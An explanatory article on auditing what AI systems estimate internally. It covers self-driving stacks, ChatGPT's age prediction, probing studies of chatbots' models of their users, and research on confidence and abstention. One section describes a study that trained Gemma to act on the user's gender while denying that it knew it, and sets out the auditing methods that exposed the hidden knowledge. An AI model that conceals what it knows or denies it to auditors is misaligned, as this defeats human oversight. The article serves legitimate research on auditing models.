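Waymo's commercial cars still represent objects explicitly, but their driving network doesn't rely on those objects alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data. The encoder outputs both objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that can hold richer information. A second network, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and choose a path for the car. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) also shows objects and sensor embeddings feeding into the decoder together.

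The decoder could bypass the object list by using the embeddings, for example to avoid a cyclist whom the list misses. Waymo's engineers can test the list's accuracy by comparing it with the objects known to be in a scene. To test whether the decoder uses the list, they could delete an object from it in a simulation, leave the embeddings unchanged and see whether the path changes.

Waymo says the objects also help the car check the safety of its plan while driving, and a separate validation layer verifies the paths that the network proposes. Explicit estimates could therefore help prevent a bad decision even if the network didn't use them to make it. How much protection the layer adds depends on how often it catches errors that the driving network misses. If both rely on the same encoder, both could miss a pedestrian whom the encoder overlooks.

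Wayve, a British company, trains a single large network to do the whole driving task. Its design also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of what this part does or how it works. It is therefore unclear whether the sub-system keeps a readable list of objects or how the driving network would use one.

Tesla went further in dropping explicit stages. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer a modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but found human values too hard to write as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes the choices he meant as subtle value judgements, which the network can learn from examples of real driving. Dropping the stages may therefore have improved Tesla's driving but made the system harder to audit.

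Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai saying that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo bases this judgement on more than 200 million driverless miles, but, as Axios notes, it also has a commercial interest in standards that favour its approach. The claim covers sensors, maps and validation as well as object lists, so it is weak evidence about what explicit objects contribute on their own.

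### The investigations of Tesla

The match between the estimates a car displays and those that drive it is already relevant to a federal investigation. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating possible traffic violations by Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Carrier Management (2025) reported that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA identified 18 complaints and one media report about FSD at red lights. These alleged, among other failures, that FSD did not stop fully, did not stay stopped, or did not detect the signal and display it correctly on the car's screen.

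NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) says the investigation will assess whether FSD detects signals accurately and responds to them appropriately. In a modular system, investigators could compare the light colour the system logged with the plan that followed. In an end-to-end network, the display and the driving may come from different outputs, so if the screen shows a green light when the real one is red, investigators can't tell from that alone whether detection or response failed. Tesla could test this by replaying recorded footage with the light's colour edited. If the icon changed but the driving didn't, or vice versa, the icon would be a poor guide to what the network was using.

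A second investigation concerns FSD's explicit estimate of whether poor visibility, such as glare or fog, has impaired its cameras. This estimate is supposed to trigger a warning to the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to recognise the impairment and warn the driver appropriately. The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, Tesla's update to the system might have prevented only three of nine crashes. In the other six, the visibility estimate might still have been wrong or late, so the driver might have received no useful warning even if the car had responded perfectly to the estimate.

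## A chatbot's estimate of who the user is

Like Tesla's visibility estimate, ChatGPT's age prediction is an explicit value that triggers a safety measure. If ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult, its safeguards for under-18s stay off, however good they are. Language models can also estimate a user's age implicitly, so auditors can compare the explicit and implicit estimates.

### ChatGPT's age category

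When OpenAI announced the feature on 20 January 2026, it named signals about the account and how its owner uses it, such as the hours of activity. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics a person discusses, so the content of conversations affects the estimate too.

If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. This version restricts violent and sexual material, as well as content about risky viral challenges and extreme dieting, and it shows no adverts. OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of a user's age.

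The account settings show one of two categories, under 18 or 18 and over. They don't show a probability or the signals behind the estimate, so an adult in the wrong category can't tell whether late-night use or some topic of conversation was responsible. OpenAI may also move someone to the under-18 category after months of using the adult version, in which case it sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age.

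An outside company, Persona, checks ages using a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona sends OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction, so a selfie may replace an estimate based on behaviour with one based on a face. After verification, OpenAI stops running the age model on that account. Users can also object by email. According to the help page, verification isn't available for every account.

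TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adult subscribers whom ChatGPT had put in its teen version. One user threatened to cancel rather than send a selfie. Such anecdotes show that errors happen, but not how often they happen.

Verification also lets outsiders test whether ChatGPT uses the category. An adult in the teen version could send a fixed set of requests several times, verify their age, and send them again. If OpenAI hasn't changed anything else in the meantime, a consistent difference in the answers comes from the category.

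### What an auditor could do with error rates

Neither of OpenAI's two pages gives error rates for the age model. An auditor would want the hit rate, which is the share of minors the model flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of adults it flags. The base rate, the share of accounts that belong to minors, matters too:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

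Teenagers who give their true age at sign-up get the safeguards without the model, so it is most useful for accounts that gave an adult age. Teenagers probably make up a much smaller share of those accounts than of all users.

The figures in this table are invented. Each column describes 1 million accounts. In the first two, the model flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. In the last, it is more cautious and flags 97% of minors and 15% of adults.

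| | 10% are minors | 3% are minors | 3% are minors, cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 90,000 | 27,000 | 29,100 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Adults flagged | 45,000 | 48,500 | 145,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 36% | 17% |

The same model's flags are mostly right if 10% of users are minors, but mostly wrong if 3% are. Being more cautious protects another 2,100 minors and puts another 97,000 adults in the teen version, or about 46 adults for each extra minor. That tradeoff may be justified, since an adult loses some features while a child might see something harmful. But nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the tradeoff without the rates.

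Records of corrections would help an auditor measure only one kind of error, adults wrongly flagged as minors. Suppose 30,000 of the 48,500 wrongly flagged adults in the middle column verify their age. An auditor would then know that the false alarm rate is at least 30,000 out of 970,000 adults, or about 3.1%. The 3,000 missed teenagers would not appear in these records, since they have little reason to complain and, according to the help page, accounts already identified as adult don't get the option to verify. To measure misses, an auditor would need a sample of accounts whose owners' ages are known from another source, such as families who agree to take part.

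### Reading four traits from Llama 2

Researchers have studied the implicit form with probes. In 2024, for example, Chen and colleagues trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Garg counts this work among four influential probing studies.

Chen and colleagues trained two probes for each trait. For the reading probe, they added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot begins to state its guess about the user, and used the activations at the end of that sentence. The control probe used the activations at the end of the user's last message, when the model is about to answer.

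To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite groups, such as adolescent and older adult. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the groups, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Trait | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: steering success |
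|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

Steering could also change the facts in an answer. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first listed both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues pushed its estimate of the user towards low socioeconomic status, its answer stated there were no direct flights.

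### A dashboard for users

Chen and colleagues built the probes into a chatbot called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation showed the most likely group for each trait, with a confidence percentage. Users could also pin a trait to steer the model towards or away from a group, which produced a new answer.

The 19 participants asked for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the display, and one with the display and controls. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. They scored 94% to 98% on synthetic conversations, but real users may have revealed less about themselves. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but with eight men and eleven women, the difference could be due to chance.

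Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, often by changing a trait. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his status to low. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Participants might have learned less from a display without controls, since they learned a good deal by changing traits.

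Seeing the chatbot's guesses about them also made five participants uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. The man with the Maldives trip saw the panel class him as female while the chatbot suggested dresses. Although the panel had his gender wrong, it apparently showed correctly how the model was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

### The floor under a probe score

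The 98% for age looks like strong evidence that the model estimates its user's age. Garg objected in October 2026 that a probe score has no fixed meaning, because the text alone may give the answer away. He proposes comparing each score with two reference points:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here T is the quantity the probe predicts and I is the full input to the model. O is a restricted description of that input, which the auditor has to choose in advance. Var(T) is how much T varies, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, once O is known. The floor is therefore the share of the variation that O can explain, and the ceiling is the share that the whole input can explain. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes:

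share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.90. If the floor is 0.60, the probe has covered two thirds of the gap between floor and ceiling. If the floor is 0.78, it has covered only a sixth, and the same score is much weaker evidence that the model has inferred anything.

For categories such as age groups, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation. He found the floor for Chen and colleagues' probes by training simple classifiers on their conversations, without a language model, using single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters. He couldn't estimate the ceiling, so he set it to 1.

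| Trait | Floor from wording (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Headroom recovered by reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 11% |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 27% |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −24% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 14% |

All four reading probes fall within the floor's interval, and all four control probes fall below the floor. Garg advises against reading much into the last column. The headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so a small difference in accuracy becomes a large percentage. For age, one percentage point of accuracy is eight of the 800 conversations in Chen and colleagues' test set.

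The floor is high because Chen and colleagues told the role-playing models to make each conversation reflect the user's trait. The role-played user's messages alone gave almost the same floor as the whole conversation. Some of the cues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the age and gender classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama 2, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender.

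Chen and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. Their probes were generally more accurate in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. Garg's result weakens that argument. Deeper layers might only arrange the same cues in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

Some probes still do well under this method. The spelling of place names alone is enough to predict coordinates around the world with a score of 0.61, because names give clues to language and region. A published probe on the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.91, closing 77% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score.

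Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that Llama 2 has a user model, but he does not claim that it has no estimate of its user's age. A model with an excellent estimate would also score about 0.98 on these conversations, so the score cannot distinguish it from a model without one. He says a proper test needs conversations whose wording doesn't give the trait away.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes to predict users' traits from Gemma's activations, using Community Alignment, a data set of conversations with real people. In some later layers, the probes beat guessing for most traits, but their scores were generally below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every group equally. The scores alone don't establish whether Gemma lacks a good estimate of these users or the conversations contain too little information for anyone to make one.

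### How far steering answers the objection

Chen and colleagues' steering results answer part of Garg's objection. His classifier shows that a user's wording predicts age, but it doesn't test what the language model does with that information. Steering along the control probes' directions changed the answers as intended for at least 28 of the 30 questions on every trait, so something along those directions affects the output.

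The meaning of the directions is less clear. The probes learned "child" from conversations in which children wrote simple sentences about childish topics. Pushing the model along that direction might make it treat its user as a child, or might only make simple words and school topics more likely. GPT-4 judged only which of two answers better suited a younger person, and either effect would have been enough to decide that comparison. The missing flights to Hawaii are harder to explain by vocabulary, but an association between low income and cheap travel could explain the omission without any estimate about this particular user.

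Chen and colleagues also used a strong push, applying it in ten layers and repeating it until the answer was complete. This shows what effect a direction can have, but not how much the model relies on it in an ordinary conversation. To test that, researchers could remove the direction without pushing the other way, then check whether answers to adults and children became more alike. They could compare the result with the effect of removing a direction for childish topics.

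### Guesses based on stereotypes

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. The paper criticised Chen and colleagues' data because the models that wrote it conveyed traits mostly through stereotypes. In the paper's own conversations, users followed templates. Each user gave an introduction, with or without a trait such as "16-year-old", and then talked for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. This produced 14,000 conversations with each of three open models.

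They trained their probes only on the introductions, and included a "no information" class for users who hadn't stated a trait. This partly answers Garg's objection. A text classifier trained on the introductions would not learn to connect miso soup with Asian users, because miso soup never appears in them. Yet when users who hadn't mentioned their race talked about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe on Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The association must therefore have come from the models.

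That still doesn't prove that Gemma was estimating the user's race while recommending food. These probes, like Chen and colleagues' reading probes, read activations after an added sentence that calls for a guess, so the sentence may have prompted an estimate the model wouldn't otherwise have made.

The age probes' predictions for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" over the conversation when users gave no age and discussed neutral topics such as bread or films. The simple template sentences might be partly responsible. A company that used such a probe to detect underage users would get many false alarms, and a base-rate calculation like the one for ChatGPT would make the probe look even less reliable.

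Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When a user stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probes on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes also affected Gemma's answers. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked it for advice or creative writing in which the user's gender should matter, the share of answers mentioning only the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. Because the user's real gender was in the conversation throughout, this change in the answers is better evidence of a harmful estimate than a probe reading alone.

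Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by steering the model towards the group the user had stated. When users had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" often made answers mention the stereotyped group even more. Replacing the implicit estimate was therefore easier than removing it. An explicit estimate is simple to remove, because OpenAI can stop running the age model, as it does once a user has verified their age.

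### From readable traits to the neurons behind an answer

A change in a model's internal estimate of a user doesn't always affect its output. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compares models' internal estimates of a user's expertise with their observable behaviour, including the reading level of their answers. Socioeconomic status affected both. Race and gender affected the internal estimate but had no significant effect on behaviour. This could mean that the models don't use that part of the estimate, or that they use it in tasks the study didn't measure. Hiring is an obvious task to test, because race or gender can influence a model's decision without appearing in its written reasons.

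One way to find out is to start from the output and work backwards. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced answers by Llama 3.1 8B to individual neurons, the small units inside its layers. They did this in three steps:

1. Score each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to a change in it.
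2. Keep the neurons with the highest scores.
3. Replace all the others with their average activations and check that the model still behaves the same way.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. A neuron's score here depends on its effect on the output, unlike a probe's accuracy.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to user modelling, tracing how the model infers a user's gender from stated preferences. They consider that data set rather contrived, so the results are weak evidence about everyday conversations. In their most detailed example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model used a group of neurons related to Texas, and suppressing that group made it name the capitals of other states. Changing another group, which seemed to represent "state", never altered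 the model's top answer, despite the group's high scores.

Neurons that matter to an estimate can be mislabeled. Arora and colleagues used descriptions generated automatically by another system. One neuron was active in addition problems whose answers end in 7, but its description was about years in the history of American presidents. An auditor searching the descriptions for "arithmetic" would have missed it, and one searching for "child" could similarly miss a neuron that matters to the estimate of a user's age.

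### Asking the model

Asking a chatbot what it has guessed is much easier than using a probe, but it revealed almost nothing in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments. When users who hadn't stated a trait asked directly about their own race or gender, at most 2% of answers named the stereotyped group, even where the probe predicted it nearly every time. An auditor who relied on the chatbot's refusal to guess would wrongly conclude that it had made no assumption.

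Even when a model answers, its answer may not be useful. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested how well Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, could assign traits to users from their conversations. For every trait except gender and English proficiency, the model did no better than it would have by always naming the most common group.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and the 45-year-old had written about ice hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly, while Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%. Guessing would give 33%. DeepSeek attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult 90% of the time.

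Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for a free estimate, even Claude Fable 5 came close to the teenager's age in only 26% of attempts, and the three weakest models never did. The study used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes, so we can't use it to estimate how often models make this mistake. It does show how a teenager who writes formally could get past an age check based on writing style. ChatGPT also uses account behaviour, which might catch some of these users.

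### A model trained to deny what it knows

The models in these studies weren't trained to hide a particular estimate, so researchers can't be sure what there was to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) knew what there was to find because they had trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to act on the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it.

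The training data never stated the user's gender. In one version, 500 examples showed the assistant answering questions about health, clothes and similar subjects as if the user were a woman. For example, when a user asked how much iron "someone with my characteristics" needs, the assistant gave the amount for women. In another version, the answers suited a man. A further 150 examples taught the model to refuse when users asked what their gender was. Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because narrow training can leave artificial traces in the activations that make a secret too easy to read.

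They then checked that the models had learned the user's gender, since otherwise an audit could have failed because there was nothing to discover. Each model answered 400 two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma performed at or near chance. The trained models did far better, about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender.

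The auditor was a smaller language model, Gemma 3 4B. It was told that the secret was the user's gender and had to choose between male and female, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often it was right with each kind of input.

| Information for the auditor | Everyday questions | Direct questions about gender |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 51.8% | 50.5% |
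| Plus words suggested by a middle layer's activations | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| Plus descriptions of features active in that layer | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best method using text alone | not run | 97.7% |

Reading the conversation was almost useless to the auditor, partly because Cywiński and colleagues had chosen everyday questions for which gender rarely matters. Access to activations helped a great deal. When the same feature descriptions were taken from the original Gemma, the auditor got exactly 50% right, so the useful signal came from the training. One method of reading activations worked less well because it sometimes produced words for both genders and confused the auditor, which got only 55.7% right on everyday questions.

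The methods that did best on direct questions changed the form of the exchange so that the model's training to deny no longer applied, and the model then revealed the gender in its output. None of them used the model's activations. Some need more control over the text than an ordinary chat window allows, so an outside auditor might have to ask the developer for that access.

A model's denial may be harder to see through than this result suggests. Cywiński and colleagues hid the secret with a single short round of training, and longer or more thorough training might hide it better. The secret was also the same for every user, whereas a chatbot that estimates age has to do so anew in each conversation. The auditor also knew in advance which trait to look for. Otherwise, it would have had to pick out gender from everything else in the activations and then show that the model was using it.

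## Confidence and the decision to answer or abstain

Besides estimating who its user is, a language model can estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. People rely on this estimate when they decide whether to check an answer, and developers would like models to abstain when it is low. Researchers read it in three ways:

- Answer probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the answer it chose. The model computes this number in order to pick its words, so a developer can log it, but many companies don't show it to outsiders.
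- Stated confidence is what the model says when someone asks, such as "80%" or "highly likely".
- Internal confidence is what a probe reads from the model's activations.

The three measures often disagree, so an auditor cannot rely on whichever is easiest to get. Stated confidence, the one that is always available to outsiders, is usually the worst guide to whether an answer is right.

### Calibration and ranking

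A confidence reading can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. It ranks well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. The second gives 99% to each right answer and 90% to each wrong one. A cutoff at 95% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but the model is poorly calibrated because the answers at 90% are never right.

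The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers × |share right − average confidence|)

This is 0 for the first model and 0.7 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.277 for the second. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1.

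Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. Anyone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can relabel the second model's 90% as 0% and its 99% as 100%. Relabelling can't improve the first model's ranking, because that model gives every answer the same number.

### A thousand questions with and without a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain. The experiment had four phases, based on the same 1,000 factual questions. The paper reports results mainly for GPT-4o, and also for three other models.

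In phase 1, the models answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could not abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its answer probabilities and rescaled them to improve their calibration, using another 1,000 questions. In a separate run, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

| Model | Stated confidence: calibration error | Stated confidence: ranking | Answer probability: calibration error | Answer probability: ranking |
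|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.546 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.559 | 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.604 | 0.079 | 0.703 |

The calibration columns favour answer probability because they show its error after rescaling. Before rescaling, the error was 0.24 to 0.39. Relabelling stated confidence in a similar way cut Gemma's error from 0.241 to 0.018. The ranking columns are a fairer comparison because neither rescaling nor relabelling affects them, and they show that stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing. Ranking also depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o's answer probability scored 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling, which is surprisingly different from its score in the ranking columns, given that both samples came from the same collection.

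Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and said it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. It was more likely to abstain when its answer probability had been lower in phase 1. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text.

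Kumaran and colleagues inferred from a fitted curve that GPT-4o had an implicit threshold of about 77%, the confidence at which it abstained half the time. The switch from abstaining to answering was gradual, with ten extra points of confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The 77% estimate is uncertain because the curve also takes difficulty into account, while the published coefficients for confidence alone give a threshold of about 56%. The other models' thresholds were 38% for Gemma, 67.5% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek, so an auditor needs to know a model's threshold as well as its confidence to predict whether it will answer.

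Phase 4 (phase 3 was the steering experiment) gave the models an explicit threshold. The prompt told them to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it was above T%, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Higher thresholds produced more abstention. GPT-4o's behaviour fitted this rule:

threshold at which it abstains half the time = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

According to the rule, GPT-4o still abstained on half the questions where its answer probability was 80% when given a prompt to answer if it was more than 46% confident. A model that used its answer probability to follow the instruction would have abstained on half of those questions at a threshold of 80%. DeepSeek came close, at 76%. GPT-4o may have been following the instruction using some other measure of confidence, since the prompt didn't mention answer probability.

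Gemma hardly responded to the original wording of the threshold instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but developers can't assume it will follow one they write into a prompt.

### What the steering experiment supports

Phase 3 tested cause and effect by steering Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. To find a direction for confidence, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 questions with a high margin and subtracted the average for 25 with a low one. The margin is the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining.

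Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering, so the extra answers were somewhat less accurate than the ones it would have given anyway.

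Kumaran and colleagues then estimated that about 67% of the push's effect came from a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers. Another 26% came from a changed decision rule, meaning the model became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence.

The 67% is partly true by construction. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option beat every real answer. The "shift in confidence" measures the change in that margin, so it is bound to explain most changes in the choice. Because the researchers also built the steering direction from the margin, it could partly be a direction for picking option 5. The experiment therefore shows that something along this direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that an estimate of being right does.

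### Two partial readings of one signal

Stated confidence predicted abstention, even though it was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In phase 2, a statistical model of GPT-4o's decisions had a fit score of 0.153 when it included answer probability, 0.148 when it included stated confidence instead, and 0.215 when it included both. Each measure added predictive information in all four models, and the correlation between the two was only 0.32 to 0.43.

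To see where answer probability and stated confidence come from, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered in phase 1. The probes explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Most of this was variation that the other measure could not explain. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in stated confidence than answer probability did alone, and 45 points more of the variation in answer probability than stated confidence did alone. Once the activations were included, neither measure helped to predict the other. The researchers conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal signal.

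The activations also predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with a ranking score of 0.77 for the part of this behavior that the two readings left unexplained. But they were poor at predicting whether the answer was right, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.62 for answer probability. Access to the activations would therefore have helped an auditor more in predicting what Gemma would do than in finding its mistakes.

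An auditor who sees only a model's stated confidence, as outsiders normally do, can draw only limited conclusions from it. If the model abstains less after an update while its stated confidence stays the same, its decision rule may have changed, but so may a part of the signal that stated confidence doesn't capture. An auditor who sees only answer probability has the same difficulty. Seeing both is better, though the 0.77 suggests that the two measures together still miss much of the signal.

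### When stated confidence is formed

When asked for its confidence, a model might compute it then or retrieve an estimate it computed earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and the word "Confidence" with a colon, in that order. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If those activations contain a confidence estimate that the model later uses, the model computed that estimate before it read the request.

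Several experiments point to the line break:

- Steering: pushing the activations there towards high or low confidence changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the same kind of push worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
- Patching: the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless averages, which made the rating collapse to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring those at the next token recovered none.
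- Swapping: when they copied the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the question and answer on the page stayed the same. Copying from another question with a high rating had much less effect.
- Attention blocking: they prevented the final colon from drawing on particular earlier words. Cutting it off from the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed 21%.

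With the full prompt, blocking that last link had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. When the researchers cut off all later text from the line break, 20% of ratings changed. This result and the order of the layers are good evidence that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. It probably takes other routes too, since most ratings stayed the same after that cut, and restoring the line break's activations recovered only part of the lost confidence.

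The rating also reflected more than the answer's probability. Six summaries of the answer's word probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the line break explained another 38%.

The experiments don't fully support Kumaran and colleagues' claim that the model forms its confidence estimate automatically while it answers. In the main experiments, the model was reading an answer after an opening line that said it had given that answer earlier. The line doesn't mention confidence, but it may prompt an evaluation that wouldn't happen in an ordinary conversation.

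### Is stated confidence faithful?

These results show that stated confidence depends on an internal state that exists before the confidence is requested. They don't establish that it is faithful, because a faithful estimate has to reflect what produced the output. Here there are two outputs to consider, the answer and the decision to give it.

The evidence suggests that stated confidence doesn't faithfully reflect how the model produces its answer. The researchers repeated their interventions at the token just before the answer, whose activations directly produce the answer's first word. Steering, patching and disrupting these activations all left the confidence rating unchanged. Stated confidence seems to be a judgement of a finished answer, and it doesn't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at that answer, just as a written explanation can leave out what decided an answer.

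A model's stated confidence predicts whether it will give or withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". On average, the ranking score of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for this choice than for correctness. Answer probability showed no such difference.

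That pattern could arise simply because a model acts on its ratings. If it withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could account for. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right, the remainder should be noise. In the four models that didn't reason in writing, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median score of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49). So stated confidence contains information specific to the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

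Activations support the same reading. A probe applied just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, before anyone mentioned abstaining, could predict whether it would later abstain with a score of about 0.94. The score for predicting whether the answer was right was only 0.66. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. That direction came from activations recorded when abstaining wasn't an option, which answers much of the objection to the earlier steering experiment.

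The main experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* used models instructed not to reason in writing, so the results may not apply to the way most people now use them. The researchers repeated some of the tests on Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers. Patching and swapping activations at the line break still worked, but disrupting them there had no effect, apparently because information about confidence was also spread through the written reasoning. Magistral gave its top rating about 92% of the time, which left little variation to study. It also had to rate its confidence without first reasoning about the rating.

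Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, suggest that having a model solve a problem and rate its confidence together does harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, they compared a direction for stated confidence with one for accuracy, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same). The value reached +0.26 when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both together. They also trained separate probes for the two quantities and found the directions nearly perpendicular. This result is less striking, because the probes came from different prompts, and two unrelated directions among thousands of activations are nearly perpendicular by default.

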